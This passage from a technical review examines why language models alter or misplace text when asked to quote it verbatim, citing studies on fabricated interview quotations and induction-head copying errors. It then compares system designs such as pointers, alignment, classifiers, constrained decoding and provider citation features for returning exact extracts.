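|---|---|---|
| Model | Copilot chatbot, September 2024 | GPT-4o through a programming interface, December 2025 |
| Material supplied | The whole dataset at once | One interview at a time |
| Instructions | One complex prompt for all six phases of the analysis | Short prompts for separate steps |
| Quotations checked | 8 | A sample of 21 out of 273 |
| Result | None verbatim, 1 modified, 7 fabricated | All 21 traced to the data, 4 of them with words left out |

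De Paoli describes all 21 quotations as traced verbatim, but the four with missing words would fail an exact search. In the printed example, a practitioner says "there's never any childcare or school holidays or whatever" and adds, a few words later, that this is something "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o joined the two parts without an ellipsis, giving "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide", so a reader would think the practitioner had said that sentence.

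De Paoli points out that researchers also shorten quotations when they write up results, and that the original published study had trimmed the same passage. That is a fair defence against the charge of fabrication. Still, only 17 of the 21 quotations (81%) were complete copies. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 92%. None of the 21 quotations was invented, but the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 13%.

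The two results are compatible because Jowsey and colleagues tested what a chatbot produced from one very large request, whereas De Paoli tested a script that divided the work into small steps. De Paoli argues that models handle large amounts of text poorly, which fits the earlier finding that Copilot took most of its quotations from the first two or three pages of the data. But De Paoli changed the model, the amount of text and the instructions at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most. Running GPT-4o with both procedures on the same interviews would help settle the question.

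In November 2025, *Correction* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) replaced the first study's supplementary list of quotations and the figure on their accuracy because the originals were incorrect. Anyone citing the exact counts for a particular dataset should check them against the corrected files.

### The rates by type of measure

The percentages below are comparable only within a row, because each row counts something different. The ranges run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

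| What the rate counts | Study and material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations that match the cited section exactly | Zhang and colleagues, *Verifiable by Construction*: clinical guidelines | 45% to 100% |
| Quotations that match exactly, after normalisation or across an ellipsis | Same study | 66% to 100% |
| Claims that verified quotations fully support, as judged by a model | Same study | 13% to 78% |
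| Excerpts that match the cited lines exactly | Kartáč and colleagues: veterinary research | 42% to 93% |
| Quotations that match after normalisation, with no explicit demand for exact wording | *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*: four general-purpose models, ten interviews | 41% to 95% |
| Whole answers identical to the expected text, without fine-tuning | Zhang and colleagues, *When Copying Is Hard* | Contracts 6% to 56%; articles 41% to 80%; code 54% to 97%; random strings 43% to 99% |
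| Whole answers identical to the expected text, after fine-tuning | Same study | Contracts 90% to 99%; articles 85% to 94%; code 97% to 100%; random strings 56% to 98% |
| Quotations that researchers classed as verbatim | Jowsey and colleagues: one interview dataset, Copilot | 0 of 8 |
| Quotations traced to the data with no words missing | De Paoli: the same dataset, GPT-4o | 17 of 21 |

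## Why models alter text or stop in the wrong place

The best-supported explanation for copying errors is that models lose their place in the source text. A model often finds the next word by matching the words it has just written against the source, so a repeated phrase can make it continue from the wrong passage. Another common explanation is that training for fluent, helpful answers leads models to tidy or shorten what they copy. This would fit many of the errors described so far, but there is much less direct evidence for it.

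### Copying by position and copying by context

Wen and colleagues describe two methods that a model could use to copy a text:

- **By position:** to write the twentieth word of the copy, find the twentieth word of the source passage.
- **By context:** take the last few words of the copy, find the same words in the source text, and write the word that comes after them there.

Copying by position always works if the model can keep count. Copying by context needs no counting, but it can go wrong if a phrase appears more than once with different words after it.

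Suppose a model that matches the last three words has to copy this invented text:

> The Buyer may cancel within ten days. The Seller may cancel within thirty days.

Almost every three-word sequence here occurs only once. The exception is "may cancel within", which comes before "ten" in the first sentence and before "thirty" in the second. At this point the method gives no reason to prefer either word. The effect of a wrong choice depends on which sentence the model is copying:

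- **In the first sentence,** choosing "thirty" takes the model to the end of the text. The copy reads "The Buyer may cancel within thirty days" and stops there, without the sentence about the Seller.
- **In the second sentence,** choosing "ten" takes the model back to the first. The copy gives the Seller ten days instead of thirty. The model then writes the second sentence again, because that is what comes after "ten days" in the source text.

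A model that matched four words would avoid both errors, because "Buyer may cancel within" and "Seller may cancel within" each occur only once. In general, the match has to be longer than any phrase that the source text repeats with different words after it.

Researchers call the parts of a model that do this matching induction heads. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) describes the simplest form of the mechanism, which uses two heads. A head in an early layer records, at each token, which token came before it. In a later layer, the induction head finds tokens whose record matches the current token and makes them more likely to come next. If the model has just written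 "Seller", the induction head makes "may" more likely, because "may" followed "Seller" in the source text.

Veitsman and colleagues also disabled the induction heads in several models. This made the models much worse at copying short strings of letters forwards but had little effect on copying them backwards. In models fine-tuned to copy forwards, accuracy fell to zero. Induction heads are therefore essential for at least this simple kind of copying. However, no letter occurred twice in these strings, so the models never had to choose between several matches.

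### What repetition does to copying

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus on two copying tasks. One was the two-symbol task mentioned earlier, with strings of 128 to about 4,000 symbols. Some strings consisted almost entirely of one symbol. The researchers built others by repeatedly joining two copies of a string with a random symbol between them, so that 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. In the other task, the models had to turn a list of 200 to 500 simulated sensor readings into a Python list without changing any number.

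Every model's accuracy fell as the strings and lists got longer, often to well below 50%. The researchers set Gemini to low reasoning and turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, so these models might do better with other settings.

A longer copy has more chances for error, so the effect of length alone is weak evidence about the cause. In another test, the researchers kept the length at 1,000 symbols and varied the amount of repetition. They repeated a random block of 4 to 10 symbols, then flipped each symbol with a fixed probability. With four-symbol blocks, a 2% probability leaves about 92% of the blocks intact, while a 25% probability leaves about 32%.

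GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied less accurately when more of the blocks were intact. Intact blocks make a string more regular, and regular strings are harder for a model that copies by context because more places look the same. A person would probably find them easier, because there are fewer exceptions to remember.

Copying by position would avoid this problem, but it is harder for a transformer than it sounds. Suppose the source passage has *n* tokens and *b* tokens separate it from the copy. To find the next token, the model has to look back from the latest token by this distance:

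$$\text{distance} = n + b - 1$$

The distance between each token and its copy stays the same throughout a passage, but it changes with the passage's length. A single attention layer normally weighs an earlier token by what that token and the current token are, and by how far apart they are. It can't first work out the passage's length and then look back by the right distance. Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer of this kind can copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet.

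They also prove that two layers can be enough to copy text up to a length that depends on how large the model's parameters are allowed to be. Current language models have many layers, so the one-layer theorem alone does not explain their errors. The researchers conclude that models could learn to copy by position, but training leads them to mix both methods.

In experiments with small transformers, models trained on evenly mixed strings of up to 100 symbols copied such strings perfectly but did poorly when one symbol dominated, as would be expected if they copied by context. Models trained on uneven strings handled both kinds, but failed on strings longer than those they were trained on.

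Better evidence comes from changing how a model represents position. In one experiment, researchers gave each token a line number and a place within its line, so that a token and its copy on another line had matching places. They trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters that differed only in how they represented position, and fine-tuned both to copy strings consisting mainly of one symbol. Both copied at least 99% of the shortest test strings correctly. On strings four times as long, the standard model copied none correctly, while the modified model copied 92% correctly.

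### Where the errors begin

Veitsman and colleagues examined where copies go wrong. They made 1,500 passages by shuffling words and repeating some sentences from Lorem Ipsum, the pseudo-Latin filler text designers use. The passages had up to 500 tokens each but only about 70 different ones, and their meaning didn't help a model predict the next word. The researchers had four Llama and Qwen models copy the passages, then aligned each copy with its original and identified the last correct token before each error.

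That token almost always had more than one continuation in the passage. In one example, the text to copy ended "dolorem tempora magnam." The model wrote "magnam velit neque" and then added another sentence. "Velit" had followed "magnam" earlier in the passage, so the model seems to have jumped back to that place.

Nearly every error followed an ambiguous token, and chance is unlikely to explain this. Some errors would follow ambiguous tokens by chance, because these made up about 45% of the distinct tokens in a passage. Their share of the running text was probably higher, since a token has to occur at least twice to be ambiguous.

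In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model, to copy strings and then tested it on longer ones. It still copied these perfectly when no character occurred twice, but its accuracy dropped when characters repeated.

### How far this applies to ordinary prose

Before the Lorem Ipsum test, Veitsman and colleagues checked their prompts on 500 passages of about 500 tokens each, taken from research papers published in April 2025. Two of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, copied every passage without a mistake. With a sample of this size, the true error rate is probably below about 0.6%. That figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the prompts for their perfect results. But the result shows that even a small model can copy ordinary paragraphs reliably when the prompt makes clear exactly what to copy.

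Ordinary prose often repeats words, but a few words in a row are usually enough to identify a place in the text. A string with only two symbols has just eight possible three-symbol sequences, so each occurs about 125 times on average in a string of 1,000 symbols.

The generated sensor readings in the list task repeated one cycle of 2 to 10 values exactly, whereas real readings would contain noise. A list of 500 numbers therefore had at most ten different values and at least 50 identical cycles. To copy it, a model has to keep track of how many cycles it has already written.

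*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites an experiment in which leading models copied random strings almost flawlessly but often failed to copy long runs of a single character. Given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 returned 79,984 characters in one case and 224 in another.

The results on repetition are most relevant to documents that contain long, nearly identical passages, such as contracts with parallel clauses for each party, log files, and prompts that include two drafts of the same text. A wrong match in such a document can be hard to notice because the result reads well, like the sentence giving the Seller ten days. None of these experiments used such documents, so they don't show how often wrong matches occur in practice.

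### The source margin

A model can make copying errors without losing its place. For example, it may change one letter of a long random key but copy everything after that letter correctly. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang et al.) studied such errors by measuring how strongly a model favored the correct token.

A model calculates the probability of each token from a score called a logit. If *x* is the next token in the source text and *o*[*v*] is the score of a token *v*, the source margin is:

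$$\Delta = o[x] - \max_{v \neq x} o[v]$$

The margin, Δ, is the score of the source text's next token minus the score of its best rival. The source token is *e*^Δ times as probable as that rival, so a margin of 5 makes it about 148 times as probable, and a margin of −0.1 makes it about 0.9 times as probable. If the model always picks the most probable token, it copies the source token when the margin is positive and makes an error when the margin is even slightly negative.

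For Qwen3-8B, most correctly copied tokens had large positive margins, while errors inside a passage typically occurred where the margin was slightly negative. The margin should become negative at the end of the requested passage, because the model should stop following the source text there. When the model copied too much, the margin had often stayed slightly above zero.

Zhang and colleagues traced the margin through two errors described earlier, the changed letter in a random key and the early stop in a laboratory procedure:

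- **The changed letter.** The margin dipped just below zero where the key had "IPv" and the model wrote "Ipv". A preference for familiar text is an unlikely cause, because "IPv" is the more familiar form, from the internet protocols IPv4 and IPv6.
- **The early stop.** The margin was negative at "Control", the first token of the sentence that the model left out.

The traces show where the model's preference for the source text gave way, but they don't show why.

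A small margin also doesn't show whether the model should continue or stop. Adding 1 to the source token's margin raised Qwen3-8B's average score on the three practical tasks only from 58.0% to 59.5%. The researchers explain that errors inside a passage and correct endings have similar margins, so an increase that prevents an early stop can also make the model copy too much. A correction trained to use the model's internal state raised the average to 72.9%, so that state seems to contain information about whether to continue, even when the model makes the wrong choice.

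Near ties probably don't explain most of the errors on contracts, because sampling at a temperature of 0.7 hardly changed the scores in the previous section. At that temperature, a correct token with a margin of −0.1 would beat its closest rival about 46% of the time, so sampling should have corrected many of the wrong answers if near ties had caused them. The model more likely assigned a much higher probability to a different answer, such as one with other boundaries or another format. This fits the earlier finding that a few hundred training examples corrected most of these answers.

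### Training for fluent answers

Developers train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, and people usually prefer clean, concise text. This training could lead a model to correct a spelling mistake or drop an aside when it should be copying. It could be why, in examples from earlier sections, ChatGPT left out "Tough challenge:" at the start of a news sentence and GPT-4o condensed an interviewee's rambling answer into one smooth sentence. Jumping between repeated phrases would not readily explain either change.

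A model could favour corrected spellings even before it is trained to give helpful answers, because it first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents in which correct spellings are far more common than misspellings. So an error that looks like tidying isn't proof that training for helpful answers caused it.

A researcher could separate the two influences by having a model copy text containing deliberate mistakes, both before and after its training as an assistant. Veitsman and colleagues compared such versions in their Lorem Ipsum test. In both, errors began almost exclusively after ambiguous tokens, so a model can lose its place without assistant training. However, shuffled pseudo-Latin contains little that a model would tidy, so the comparison provides almost no evidence for or against this explanation.

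*LinguDistill* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from models that read text in images. The researchers trained one such model on the outputs of a text-only language model, which strengthened its bias toward normal language. The resulting model failed on 11 of 50 items containing meaningless text, while another version failed on 4. The researchers report that it turned non-words into real words. In other tasks it sometimes found the right text but reworded it, which they link to the text-only model's training on abstractive text.

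This evidence is weak. The difference between 11 and 4 errors could partly be due to chance, and one of the printed errors turns "beer" into "6er", which looks less like a word than the original. Letters in an image can also be hard to make out, so a model has to rely more on which words are likely. Text in the prompt doesn't have this problem.

The idea that training for helpful answers makes chatbots tidy the text they copy is therefore still conjecture. Some of the same errors may instead come from prompts that don't make clear that the wording must be exact, as in the test on parent-teacher interviews.

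### A test that separates the causes

To find out why a particular model makes errors, a user can test it on the same passages under three conditions:

1. **Copy a marked passage.** Place marker lines before and after the passage in the document, and ask for an exact copy of the text between them.
2. **Choose and copy.** Remove the markers, describe the passage, and ask for an exact copy.
3. **Choose by number only.** Number all the passages in the document, give the same description, and ask for the number of the matching passage.

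Copying a marked passage mainly tests reproduction, because the model doesn't have to choose the passage or decide where it ends. Choosing by number tests only the choice. The pattern of errors suggests where the problem lies:

| Copy a marked passage | Choose and copy | Choose by number only | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many errors | Many errors | Few errors | Reproducing the text |
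| Few errors | Many errors | Many errors | Choosing the passage, or an unclear description |
| Few errors | Many errors | Few errors | Finding where the passage starts and ends, or doing both jobs at once |
| Many errors | Many errors | Many errors | Both choosing and reproducing |

The success rates also allow a rough calculation. If errors in choosing and reproducing are independent and nothing else goes wrong, then:

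$$p_{\text{choose and copy}} \approx p_{\text{marked}} \times p_{\text{number}}$$

For example, a model that copies 97% of marked passages correctly and chooses the right number 90% of the time should succeed on about 87% of the choose-and-copy requests. If it succeeds on only 70%, the user should first check the remaining failures for boundary errors. With 200 passages, each rate would have a margin of error of roughly two to six percentage points, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

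If the model makes errors even when copying marked passages, the next step is to see which passages cause them. The test set should include ordinary prose, random characters, passages with a near-duplicate elsewhere in the document, and passages with deliberate spelling mistakes or doubled words. The errors then have different implications:

- **Words from the near-duplicate appear in the copy.** The model is probably matching context and has jumped to the wrong place.
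- **The model corrects the deliberate mistakes.** It is tidying the text. The user can repeat the test with an instruction to preserve all mistakes. If the corrections stop, the model can copy the text and the original request was not explicit enough.
- **Only the random characters contain errors.** The model probably relies on meaning to help it copy, so it may be safe for prose but not for access keys.
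- **The copy ends before the closing marker.** The model stops too early even when the boundary is clear, so a better description of the passage is unlikely to help.

The document, model settings and output format should stay the same throughout, apart from the markers and numbers. The model should return copies as plain text, because a format such as JSON can introduce its own errors.

Published results cover only part of this design. The test on research papers resembles the marked-passage condition, and the contract task in *When Copying Is Hard* resembles the condition in which the model chooses text and then copies it. But Zhang and colleagues did not ask the models to identify clauses by number, so it is unclear how much of DeepSeek V4 Pro's low score on contracts came from choosing the wrong clauses.

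## Designing a system that returns exact text

A better prompt or a stronger model makes exact copies more common, but only a program can guarantee them. In some designs, the model writes out the passage and a program checks or corrects it. In others, the model gives only the passage's location, and a program copies the text from the stored document. No design guarantees that the passage is the one the user wanted.

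### Copy and check

The simplest design needs only an ordinary chat model and a text search:

1. Ask for the passage as plain text and require the exact wording.
2. Search the source text for the returned passage, first exactly and then after normalisation.
3. If the search finds a match, return the matching characters from the source text instead of the model's version.
4. If it finds none, try again with a different prompt or model, then hand the request to a person.

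Returning the source's own characters restores any capital letters or punctuation that the normalised search ignored.

With this step, every passage the system returns is exact, but some passages will be missing. In the test on clinical guidelines, the check would have rejected 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations, even with allowances for format and ellipses. The system should therefore list every request it could not fill, so that a lawyer can tell a contract with no termination clause from one whose clause was quoted but rejected by the check.

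Changing the prompt or model for the second attempt matters because rerunning the same prompt hardly changed the scores in the earlier tests with added randomness.

Copying also adds to the cost because the model has to write out every word, and providers usually charge more for output than for input. Bendová and colleagues report that extracting offence descriptions with Gemini 2.0 Flash costs about $0.49 per 1,000 verdicts. At the prices they used, the copied text accounts for about a quarter of that.

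### Pointers

A model can also return a pointer, such as a sentence number, and leave the copying to a program:

1. Split the source text into sentences or paragraphs, number them, and store where each one begins and ends.
2. Give the model the numbered text and ask only for the numbers of the relevant passages.
3. Check that the numbers exist, then copy the corresponding text from the stored document.

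The model returns only a passage's number and a program copies the text, so the model can't alter the wording. But if the number is wrong, the program copies the wrong passage exactly, and the result looks no different from a correct one.

Chhikara, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *LaMSUM*, report a failure of this design. They wanted to summarise posts from a website where people report harassment, keeping the users' exact words. They numbered the posts and asked for only the numbers of the best ones, for example the best 50 out of 100. The models returned either all the odd numbers or all the even ones. They give no failure rate, but they conclude that a model should write out the content instead of only numbers.

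The task may have encouraged this shortcut. There are 50 odd numbers between 1 and 100, so a model can meet the requested count by listing them without judging any posts. A model asked for one or two termination clauses has no such pattern to use. The main experiments also used small models from 2024, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

More recent evidence suggests that wrong pointers are still a problem, though a smaller one. In the veterinary study by Kartáč and colleagues, Mistral Small 4 gave the wrong line numbers for about one in six of the excerpts it copied word for word. But the model had to write the text as well as the numbers, so this rate may not apply to a model that only gives the number of a contract clause.

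The numbered units can be lines or larger blocks, such as a contract paragraph. OpenAI's developer guide *Citation Formatting* describes line ranges as harder for models and recommends blocks as the default. But a program that copies whole blocks returns more unwanted text when the blocks are larger.

A simple safeguard is to ask the model for both the passage's number and its first five words. The program rejects the answer if those words don't match the start of the passage with that number. This catches cases where the model gives the wrong number for the passage it chose, but not cases where it chose the wrong passage.

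Another safeguard is to ask several times, with the passages in a different order each time. Chhikara and colleagues shuffled each batch of posts three times and combined the three selections by vote. All four models scored higher on ROUGE with shuffling and voting than without, although they returned text instead of numbers. Shuffling would also expose a model that always picks odd-numbered passages, since its selections would change with the order. Shuffling suits independent posts better than contract clauses, which often refer to the clause before.

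Pointers add a few input tokens for the numbers but eliminate almost all of the output. In the court study, using them would have cut the cost by at most a quarter, because most of the cost came from the prompt and the verdict. The saving would be larger for long passages.

### Copy and align

A third design lets the model write the passage and then replaces it with the source text:

1. Ask the model for the passage, as in copy and check.
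2. Find the stretch of the source text that most resembles the model's version.
3. If the two are similar enough, return the stretch from the source text. Otherwise, reject the answer.

Bendová and colleagues used this design for their Slovak verdicts. An exact search would have rejected 74 of the 100 outputs they examined, but nearly all of these were close enough to the source for alignment to work.

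The verdicts were well suited to alignment because the program had to find one long passage that took up almost a third of an average verdict, and there was little else to confuse it with. But alignment can't repair boundary errors. If the model stops a sentence early, the closest stretch of source text will usually stop there too.

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, applied alignment to much shorter passages. Their system, FullCite, has a model answer questions from several documents and follow each claim with a document identifier and a verbatim quotation. If the quotation doesn't match the document, the program looks for the passage with the highest Jaccard similarity. With *A* as the set of words in the quotation and *B* as the set of words in the passage, this is:

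$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score is the number of words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. FullCite uses a threshold of 0.7. In one example, a document on schools refers to "culturally responsible" learning environments, but the model wrote "culturally responsive". The two sentences share 13 of 15 distinct words, so the score is 0.87 and the program restores "responsible".

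Yeginbergen and colleagues tested FullCite by measuring how well the quotations matched passages marked as evidence. On ASQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 12.8 with prompting alone to 61.9 with alignment. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 28.8 to 20.9.

With alignment, the citation rate on ASQA rose from 17% to 49%. Correcting a few words is unlikely to account for a gain that large, and the version with alignment also retried invalid answers up to three times. If every attempt failed, the system declined to answer, which happened for 42% of ASQA questions, compared with 0.2% for prompting alone.

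### How alignment can return the wrong passage

Alignment always produces text that looks right, because the text comes from the source. To see how it can go wrong, take an invented contract with two similar clauses:

> 9.1 The Customer may terminate this Agreement on thirty days' written notice.
>
> 9.2 The Supplier may terminate this Agreement on ninety days' written notice.

In this example, a user asks for the clause that lets the Supplier terminate, which is clause 9.2. The table compares what each design returns when the model makes each of three mistakes.

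| The model's mistake | Copy and check | Pointers | Copy and align |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds 9.2 but writes "prior notice" | Rejects the text | Mistake can't occur, because the program does the copying | Returns 9.2 with "written" restored |
| It starts copying 9.2 but writes "thirty days'" | Rejects the text | Mistake can't occur, because the program does the copying | May return 9.1 |
| It chooses 9.1 | Returns 9.1 | Returns 9.1 | Returns 9.1 |

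In the second row, the model wrote "The Supplier may terminate this Agreement on thirty days' written notice". This sentence differs from each clause by one word, so its Jaccard similarity to both is 10/12, or 0.83. A program that keeps the first of two equal matches returns 9.1, the Customer's clause. A lawyer might notice the wrong party, but a program that collects notice periods would record thirty days for the Supplier.

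Copy and check would have flagged this error, but alignment hides it because the returned text is an exact copy of a real clause.

Raising the threshold doesn't remove the risk. If the model replaces *k* words in a passage of *n* different words with new ones, the Jaccard similarity is (*n* − *k*)/(*n* + *k*). At a threshold of 0.7, a passage with three words in twenty replaced still matches. Jaccard similarity also ignores word order, so "The Customer shall pay the Supplier" and "The Supplier shall pay the Customer" score 1.

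A better rule requires a clear gap between the best match and the second best. When the model writes "prior notice", clause 9.2 scores 0.83 and clause 9.1 only 0.57, so the program can safely choose 9.2. When the model writes "thirty days'", the scores are equal and the program should reject the answer. The program should also keep the model's original version so a reviewer can see what changed.

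Alignment is most dangerous when it has no threshold for rejecting an answer. *LaMSUM* returns the post with the smallest edit distance from the model's text if that distance is low enough. Otherwise, it returns the post that shares the most keywords with that text. Chhikara and colleagues added this second step to handle posts the model had made up. The step replaces an invented post with a real person's report of a different incident. If no post shares a keyword, the printed algorithm leaves the position at −1, which in Python would select the last post in the list.

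### A classifier that marks the words

Copying errors also disappear if the model can't write at all. VerbatimRAG, the framework behind the token-labelling system that Recski and colleagues built for research papers, works in five steps:

1. A search finds excerpts that may answer the user's query.
2. A small classifier reads the query with each excerpt and estimates how likely each token is to be evidence.
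3. The program keeps tokens with a probability of at least 0.2 and converts them into character positions.
4. It drops spans shorter than 10 characters and joins spans that are at most 20 characters apart.
5. It copies the text at the remaining positions.

The wording always matches the stored text, but the rules for joining and dropping spans affect how much of it the user receives. Suppose the classifier marks all of clause 9.2 except "ninety days'". The gap is only 14 characters, so the program fills it and returns the complete clause. But if the classifier marks only "ten days" in another clause, the program discards the span because it has only eight characters.

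The classifier can also miss a condition at the end of a clause, and joining won't restore it. On the researchers' own benchmark, the classifier marked only 45% of the relevant words, although it was more selective than the large language models they tested.

The guarantee also covers only the stored text, not the original document. Recski and colleagues converted PDFs to text with software that replaces some formulas and figures with placeholders, so an exact copy of the stored text can lack a formula that appears in the PDF.

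The classifier needs little computing power to run. It has 150 million parameters and took about 0.47 seconds per excerpt on an ordinary processor without a graphics card, while the large language models took between 0.38 and 1.63 seconds. Most of the effort goes into training. Recski and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B, label about 21,000 training examples. This avoided most of the manual work, but the classifier may have learned that model's mistakes.

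### Constrained decoding

Another approach is to control how a language model chooses each token. The strictest version blocks every token that doesn't continue some passage of the source text. One version of FullCite applies a constraint like this when the model quotes a document, but lets it write claims freely.

A strict constraint guarantees exact wording but can force the model to continue from the wrong place in the document. One document on schools contains "culturally responsive learning environments" in a heading and "culturally responsible learning environments" in the sentence the model was copying. Yeginbergen and colleagues write that constrained decoding would have rejected the word "responsive". But a decoder that accepts text from any position in the document would allow "responsive" because it appears in the heading. The model would then have to continue with the text after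 the heading, which is a comment about teachers.

When FullCite's constrained version fails, it retries up to three times, raising the temperature by 0.5 each time. The temperature starts at 0.7, so the last attempt runs at 2.2, which makes the model's choices much more random. The system declined 57% of ASQA questions but only 5% of BioASQ questions.

CopyGen, which Zhang and colleagues introduce in *When Copying Is Hard*, uses a softer constraint. It adds three small networks to a language model without changing the model's own parameters:

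1. **Trigger.** A program finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also occurs in the source text. If the run has at least five tokens, the first network decides whether to start copying.
2. **Length proposal.** The second network estimates how many more tokens to copy.
3. **Verification.** The model processes the proposed tokens, and the program calculates the source margin for each one. The third network adjusts these margins, and the program accepts the tokens up to the first one that fails.

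If Δ*ₖ* is the source margin of the *k*th proposed token and *bₖ* is the adjustment, the number of accepted tokens is:

$$a = \max\{L : \Delta_k + b_k > 0 \text{ for every } k \leq L\}$$

The adjustment ranges from −8 to 8. At the upper end, it can make the system select the source token even if the model assigns another token almost 3,000 times the source token's probability.

Suppose the model has written "The Supplier may terminate this", and each word is one token. These five words occur together only in clause 9.2, so CopyGen proposes the words that follow them there. If the proposal continues into the next clause, the verification step should cut it off after "written notice". On scientific articles, the median proposal for Qwen3-8B was 197 tokens long and the median accepted length was 140.

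CopyGen doesn't guarantee an exact copy. If it accepts none of the proposed tokens, the model writes the next one and may depart from the source text altogether. The model also has to write the first five tokens without help, so CopyGen can't correct it if it chooses the wrong passage.

The table gives exact-match scores on the four copying tasks described earlier, averaged over three small models.

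| Method | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| Longest-Copy | 0.0 | 12.4 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 26.3 |
| CopySpan | 3.3 | 19.5 | 85.0 | 20.4 | 32.1 |
| PICARD-style | 0.0 | 62.5 | 89.4 | 54.5 | 51.6 |
| CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 95.0 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| Fine-tuned model with CopyGen | 95.3 | 90.8 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 95.2 |

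Longest-Copy always follows the longest match in the source text and never uses the model to decide whether to continue. It can't detect where the requested passage ends, so it often copies too much. It still scored high on code, perhaps because the requested block often came last in the excerpt.

The PICARD-style decoder blocks tokens that don't fit the source text. It failed on every contract because the answers had to be in JSON, which changes quotation marks and line breaks. CopySpan is a trained network that copies whole spans, but it had trouble finding where each span should start and end.

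Zhang and colleagues also tested two methods, LLMA and CopySpec, that use the source text only to speed up the model. They accept a source token only if the model would have chosen it anyway, so their accuracy was the same as the model's.

CopyGen was much faster than any of these methods. Because it can accept many tokens at once, it raised the average speed from 59 to 901 tokens per second, though much of this gain came from random strings. On the three practical tasks, Qwen3-8B was about three times as fast with CopyGen when run on software designed for efficiency.

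Fine-tuning is the better choice if accuracy matters most. CopyGen's networks also need training examples, and fine-tuning on the same examples raised the average score to 91.3. CopyGen needs less memory to train, though. For Qwen3-8B, it takes about 19 gigabytes, compared with 36 for fine-tuning.

CopyGen also must be trained on the right kind of text. After training on articles and code, it did not improve Qwen3-8B's score on contracts. Because it needs access to the model's internal state, developers can use it with open-weight models but not with a typical chat service.

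### Citation features from model providers

Some providers build pointers into their services. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that returns quotations alongside Claude's answers. The service splits a plain text document or PDF into sentences, and Claude cites one or more of them. The service then converts each citation into the quoted text and its location. Developers can also divide a document into blocks themselves.

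The quoted text comes from the document, so Claude can't misspell it. In May 2026, Anthropic stated that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. The November version of the documentation no longer includes that sentence, but Anthropic states in a separate tutorial that the citations feature won't cite documents or locations the developer didn't provide.

A valid pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence, and some citations may be missing. When a request extracts several fields, Anthropic doesn't guarantee a value or a citation for each one. It also warns that a prompt asking for only JSON may produce few or no citations. It suggests asking for one line per field and having a program convert the lines afterwards.

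Anyone who needs exact text should keep only the quoted passages, because Claude writes the answer around them in the usual way. For plain text, the feature also gives each passage's start and end positions, so a program can copy it from the original file. For PDFs, it gives page numbers instead, and Claude can't cite scanned pages without extractable text. The feature uses slightly more input, but Anthropic doesn't charge for the quoted text as output.

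OpenAI's file search tool does less. Its answers contain references to files, but developers have to request the search results separately, according to OpenAI's *File search*. A sample reference from OpenAI includes a file name and a position but no quotation. In *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?*, an OpenAI engineer told axelrothing that the position shows where to insert the citation in the answer. It doesn't show where the evidence is in the file.

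To get exact quotations, a developer can build a pointer system using OpenAI's citation guide. The guide includes a program that reads the model's citations but checks only their form. It would accept an invented identifier such as "block99", so the developer has to check that each identifier belongs to a real block.

### Choosing a design

Some documents mark the passage so clearly that a program can find it without a language model. Slovak verdicts use a small set of phrases before and after the description of the offence. Bendová and colleagues used patterns based on these phrases and found a description in 97% of their test verdicts. The patterns produced a close match to the human-marked passage in 89.5% of verdicts, compared with 91.75% for Gemini. A program could try such patterns first and use a model only when they fail.

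If a document has no reliable markers, pointers to sentences or short paragraphs are a good starting point because they guarantee the exact wording with little overhead. There is little published evidence on how often models return the wrong sentence or paragraph number, so developers should test this on their own documents first.

| Design | Is the returned wording exact? | Main risk | Cost | When to use it |
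|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and check | Yes, if the program returns the source's characters | Missing passages | Full output, plus retries | A strong model and short quotations |
| Pointers | Yes | A wrong number returns the wrong passage | Little output, but the text needs numbering | Whole sentences, clauses or paragraphs |
| Copy and align | Yes | A similar passage replaces the right one without warning | Full output, plus a similarity search | Long, distinctive passages |
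| Classifier | Yes | Missing words or conditions | Training, then cheap to run | Many similar requests over a large collection |
| Constrained decoding | Only with a strict constraint; CopyGen gives no guarantee | Refusals with a strict constraint, copying errors with CopyGen | Access to the model's internals; CopyGen also needs training | Open-weight models and long copies |
| Provider citations | Yes for Anthropic's quoted text; OpenAI's file references contain no quotation | Missing or irrelevant citations | Slightly more input with Anthropic | Answers that need supporting quotations |

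## Judging whether the right text was selected

Even an exact extract can mislead. Take this invented passage from an engineering report:

> Some engineers argue that the bridge needs no repairs before 2030. We disagree, because two of its cables have rusted. The bridge can safely carry buses and lorries of up to 40 tonnes. This applies only with new cables in place.

A user asks whether the bridge needs repairs, and the model returns "the bridge needs no repairs before 2030". The report contains these words but rejects that claim. Another user asks how much weight the bridge can carry, and the model returns only the third sentence. That user might then send a 40-tonne lorry across without knowing that the cables are rusted.

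A text search can't catch such errors. Someone has to compare the extract with the passage around it, or with the text a person would have chosen.

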